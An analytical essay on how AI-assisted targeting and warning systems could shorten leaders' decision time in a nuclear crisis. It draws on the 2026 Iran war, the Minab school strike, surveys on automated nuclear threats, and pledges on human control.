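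In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could give their experts some common methods without opening anyone's data centres. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to think it can catch up.

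Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its controls on remote access to chips. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant separate national rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a breakthrough.

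The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define "major" or how much the human has to do. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Inspectors could not check compliance by counting chips, because a data centre looks the same whether an officer studies an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approves it in a second.

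## Time to decide in AI-assisted war, 2024 to 2026

A nuclear crisis would probably begin days or weeks before anyone fired a nuclear missile. Leaders could lose much of that time to AI, even if no government ever gave computers any role in launch orders. AI does not shorten the roughly seven minutes that an American president has to decide in Blair's timeline of a missile attack, because it does not make missiles fly faster.

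### How leaders could lose time before a launch order

If one nuclear power used AI in a conventional war to find and bomb another's radars, missile units and headquarters in hours instead of weeks, some of those targets might also serve nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an air force hunting for conventionally armed missiles could destroy nuclear-armed ones. The country under attack would have only hours to work out whether it was losing a conventional war or facing an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

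Something similar may already have happened without much help from AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the fighting lasted only four days.

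Leaders may also fear being killed before they can give an order. American and Israeli strikes in 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its senior commanders. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits intelligence "powered by AI", although informants or intercepted calls could have led to the same people. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but leaders who have them may wonder how long they would survive once a war began.

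One response is to let commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. Suppose a government gives 20 commanders this authority, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of using it by mistake in a crisis. The chance that at least one launches by mistake is about 4 per cent. Governments may also let officers order conventional strikes without asking the capital, because an enemy who acts within minutes will not wait for a reply. A fairly junior officer could then bomb something that the other side considers part of its nuclear deterrent.

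Software might also narrow the choices that leaders see. Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits the more imaginative ones. In October 1962, a program that ranked options by how quickly they destroyed the missiles in Cuba would have put air strikes first and might have left out the blockade. Kennedy's advisers needed several days to see the advantages of a blockade, and a president with a ready-made list might not take that long.

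### AI in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much AI can speed up an air campaign. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June that the Pentagon had used AI in Iran mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning. One of the main tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose targets and direct forces.

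In earlier wars, staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and checking that each served the aims of the operation. Maven helped staff do much of this in minutes, according to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, reports in AI Frontiers that they hit more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, and that Israel hit thousands more.

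Iran also used AI, including to track and target ships and helicopters. Its crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Singer says nobody has linked AI to the decision to go to war.

The pace was also a political choice. The Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left staff less time to finish checking targets, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Faster software helped staff get through a very long target list, though it could have given them more time to check each target on a shorter one.

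### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

Much of the public evidence about the causes comes from a September Bloomberg investigation that cited more than two dozen current and former American officials. They spoke anonymously about an internal Pentagon inquiry, so outsiders cannot check most of what they said. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes the Bloomberg investigation at length.

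By their account, the earliest mistakes had nothing to do with AI. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the school as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. People reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

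AI seems to have contributed mainly because people expected too much of it. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, assumed that Maven would detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. This looks like automation bias, except that staff were relying on a check the software may never have made.

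Public accounts do not establish how long anyone looked at the Minab entry or whether more time would have saved the school. Earlier reviews, done without wartime pressure, had also failed to correct the database. A civilian-protection team might still have caught the mistake by looking at a recent satellite image. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school, which is hard to explain because commercial images from 2018 already showed it.

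In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Fast targeting multiplies this kind of mistake even if the software works perfectly. If 1 per cent of the entries in a database are out of date, a force that hits 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong target, and a force that hits 1,000 will hit about ten. In a war between nuclear powers, an outdated entry might list a depot as ordinary when it now holds nuclear warheads.

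The strike also shows the limits of combining data. The note that contradicted the database was in another system, so faster analysis of the database could not have revealed the mistake.

### Whether these tools are reaching nuclear forces

The New Republic argues that the AI used against Iran is now "coming to the nuclear arsenal". Its concern is more with what planners call "left of launch" than with a computer launching missiles. "Left of launch" means action against an enemy's missiles before they take off, which can include hacking, sabotage or bombing. The term goes back at least to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. In 2019 an official review made attacks on missiles before launch part of American missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that Russia and China would see this as preparation for a first strike.

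The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI to help with strategic decisions. It also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. The magazine reports that one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 were right, which leaves an average of about 19 wrong predictions a day.

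Even from the success rate of 78 per cent, an outsider can tell little about how well the software predicts missile launches. If a country launches a missile on one day in 100, a program that always predicts no launch will be right 99 per cent of the time but will miss every launch. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know how many launches it predicted correctly and how often it predicted one that did not happen.

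Scharre and Depp give a calmer view. They say that at the Pentagon, putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to using it for planning, intelligence, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers.

The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, seemed to say the opposite in March 2026, but he was talking about using AI to analyse large amounts of data, not to launch weapons. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. He was describing his response to an official drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to sound enthusiastic.

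Scharre and Depp are probably right about nuclear command, but software that helps conventional forces find missile launchers threatens a nuclear arsenal whether or not Strategic Command uses it. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the constant tracking of other countries' nuclear forces with AI "especially destabilizing".

### Why Singer expects leaders to keep the decision

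Singer thinks governments will not let AI decide on a nuclear launch, now or later. He cites the vanity of political leaders, the law and public opinion. The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed to trust it with nuclear war would probably not stay in office long. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

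He also argues that armed forces have little military need for AI in nuclear war. Conventional forces need it to find a moving target, hit it, check the damage and repeat this thousands of times. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. This is a good reason not to automate an attack on cities or bases, but it applies less well to a strike on an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles, which would resemble the hunt for Iranian launchers that Singer himself describes.

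Singer worries more about AI making people more likely to start a war, and he describes three ways this could happen. The first is an arms race in which second place seems worthless. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany built only 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain but still had a useful fleet. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many nuclear warheads. But leaders who think a small lead in AI could become permanent may not feel safe with 59 per cent of a rival's capability, let alone 16 per cent.

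The second is miscalculation. Armies are learning to deceive each other's AI, and AI-generated images have already misled heads of state. Leaders may also misjudge a new technology, as many did in 1914, when they believed railways and quick-firing guns favoured the attacker. A similar belief about AI could persuade a government that it has to strike first. Neither side will know how its AI performs against the other's until they fight.

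Machine speed is the third, by which Singer means new weapons rather than instant decisions by computers. A hypersonic glider flies no faster than an intercontinental missile, but it can steer around radars and get closer before they detect it. He says this could cut the time to decide from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He wants governments to regulate such weapons first and worry less about AI launching missiles.

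The figure may be too pessimistic for countries with warning satellites, which should still detect the rocket that launches the glider. Those countries would mainly lose radar confirmation and a good estimate of where the glider will land. AI is also only part of the cause, since in 1983 the American Pershing II missile already had a warhead that could steer to its target.

Singer is persuasive about formal control of the launch decision, but much less so when he says that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice. The staff who relied on Maven were not heads of government, and they did not think they were handing over a decision. A president could reject every AI recommendation and still choose from options that overworked staff had prepared with AI.

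### Proposals for automated retaliation

A few specialists want a machine to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin wrote that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the reasoning in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system would remove that hope because it would retaliate even if the command system were destroyed.

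Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that an automatic system does not depend on a leader's nerve. Once a country has lost its cities, its leader gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so the enemy might bet that mercy or despair would stop the leader from retaliating. It cannot count on either if a machine that nobody can switch off controls the response.

But nobody could switch it off after a mistake either. Johnson warns that hackers, false data or an attack staged by a third country could set it off. The case for automation is weakest for the United States, because its submarines on patrol would survive a sudden attack, and better-protected communications could remove much of the danger to command. The Soviet Union had more reason to fear losing its leaders, but even its Perimeter system apparently left the final step to officers in a bunker.

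Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different use of automation, in threats to start a nuclear war. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from President Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

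The first survey covered 800 members of the public in September 2023.

| Response in the first survey | Vague threat | Explicit nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning | 35 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Supported using missiles and strike aircraft anyway | 54 per cent | 45 per cent |

The explicit figures combine the human and automated versions. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the computer was in control than when Putin was. About 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the human one.

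A second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024 left out the sentence that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. A third, in October 2024, put both versions to 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz say all three surveys gave some, though somewhat inconsistent, evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective. The public thought the automated system was more likely to cause an accident, but the members of Parliament did not.

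The surveys are useful because there is no historical record of such threats, but they probably overstate the advantage of automation. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this, since it could secretly keep an off switch. Explicit threats also had a drawback, because they made the public more afraid of Russia and more willing to spend on defence than the vague warning did.

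An automated threat also becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance each day of mistaking something harmless for a NATO attack. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99^30). Schwartz and Horowitz warn governments that an enemy might find such a system tempting, though they do not recommend it.

### What the pledges cover

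On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance. Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither leader would have considered anything else. The statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI write the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options without violating it.

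In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding.

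The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapon state voted against or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

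Governments that had promised human control could vote this way without contradicting themselves, because the resolution covers whole systems and not only the decision to launch. It also calls for nuclear disarmament, which some of them may have objected to. The wider scope explains the British and French votes less well, since both countries had already pledged human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions. The American delegation complained that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

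In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a declaration in Rome. Kimball, who spoke at their assembly, says they called on governments to act now, with the help of AI developers, to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The declaration could influence governments but does not bind them. In December the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

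| Pledge or appeal | Who supported it | What it covers | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 countries, but no nuclear weapon state | Nuclear command systems as a whole | No |
| Rome declaration, July 2026 | Laureates, technologists and nuclear experts | AI in nuclear operations | No |

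### What human control would need in practice

People decided to attack the site in Minab, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between countries must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball points out that countries have not even agreed on what "human in the loop" means.

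At a minimum, the person deciding needs to know where a warning came from, how old the information is and which sources disagree. Maven could have shown its users the date of the last image of each target and left out any target without a recent one. Someone who does not depend on the software should also be able to object and have time to be heard. The options shown to leaders should always include waiting, with an honest account of which forces would survive if they waited.

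Screen design cannot provide this time if a country's war plan depends on launching within minutes. Kimball therefore wants nuclear states to stop relying on prompt retaliation and to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment to human control.

He also suggests technical talks about "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear war. Stock exchanges have something similar. After automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too quickly. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but a military that pauses alone may lose the battle, so rivals would probably have to agree on firebreaks and find a way to trust that the other side had installed them.

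In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in major military operations. Their agreement raises the same difficulties on a much larger scale. The two countries could start by using an exercise to show each other how an officer would challenge a machine's warning, without revealing codes or targets. Each would learn whether the other had a serious procedure, though not whether it would follow that procedure in a war.

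### How faster analysis could leave leaders more time

Faster software can also help leaders wait. Schwartz and Horowitz note that better warning systems may give them more time to consider a response. Rhombus says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that apparent nuclear preparations at Pakistani bases were something else. The company has a commercial reason to say this, but leaders would want help quickly ruling out a false alarm.

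AI might catch mistakes like those people missed at Minab. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck old intelligence and search for reasons to reject a target. The tools have already found some anomalies, according to an anonymous source cited by Zee News.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on how much it also speeds up the enemy. Suppose a government expects the enemy's next move in 12 hours, and its staff need 8 hours to work out what has happened. That leaves its leaders 4 hours to think. If AI cuts the staff work to 1 hour, they have 11. But if the enemy also uses AI and can move after 3 hours, they have only 2, less than they had without AI. Johnson thinks this is the likely result, because AI tools that seem to give commanders more time also speed up the war.

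His argument applies best once fighting has begun. Before that, faster analysis does not necessarily make the other side act sooner. In October 1962, software that recognized the Soviet missiles in Cuba as soon as the spy plane's film was ready might have given Kennedy another day to think before he had to tell the country. The extra day would have helped only because Khrushchev did not know the Americans had found the missiles. Today commercial satellites might photograph the same sites, and anyone with similar software could announce the discovery first.
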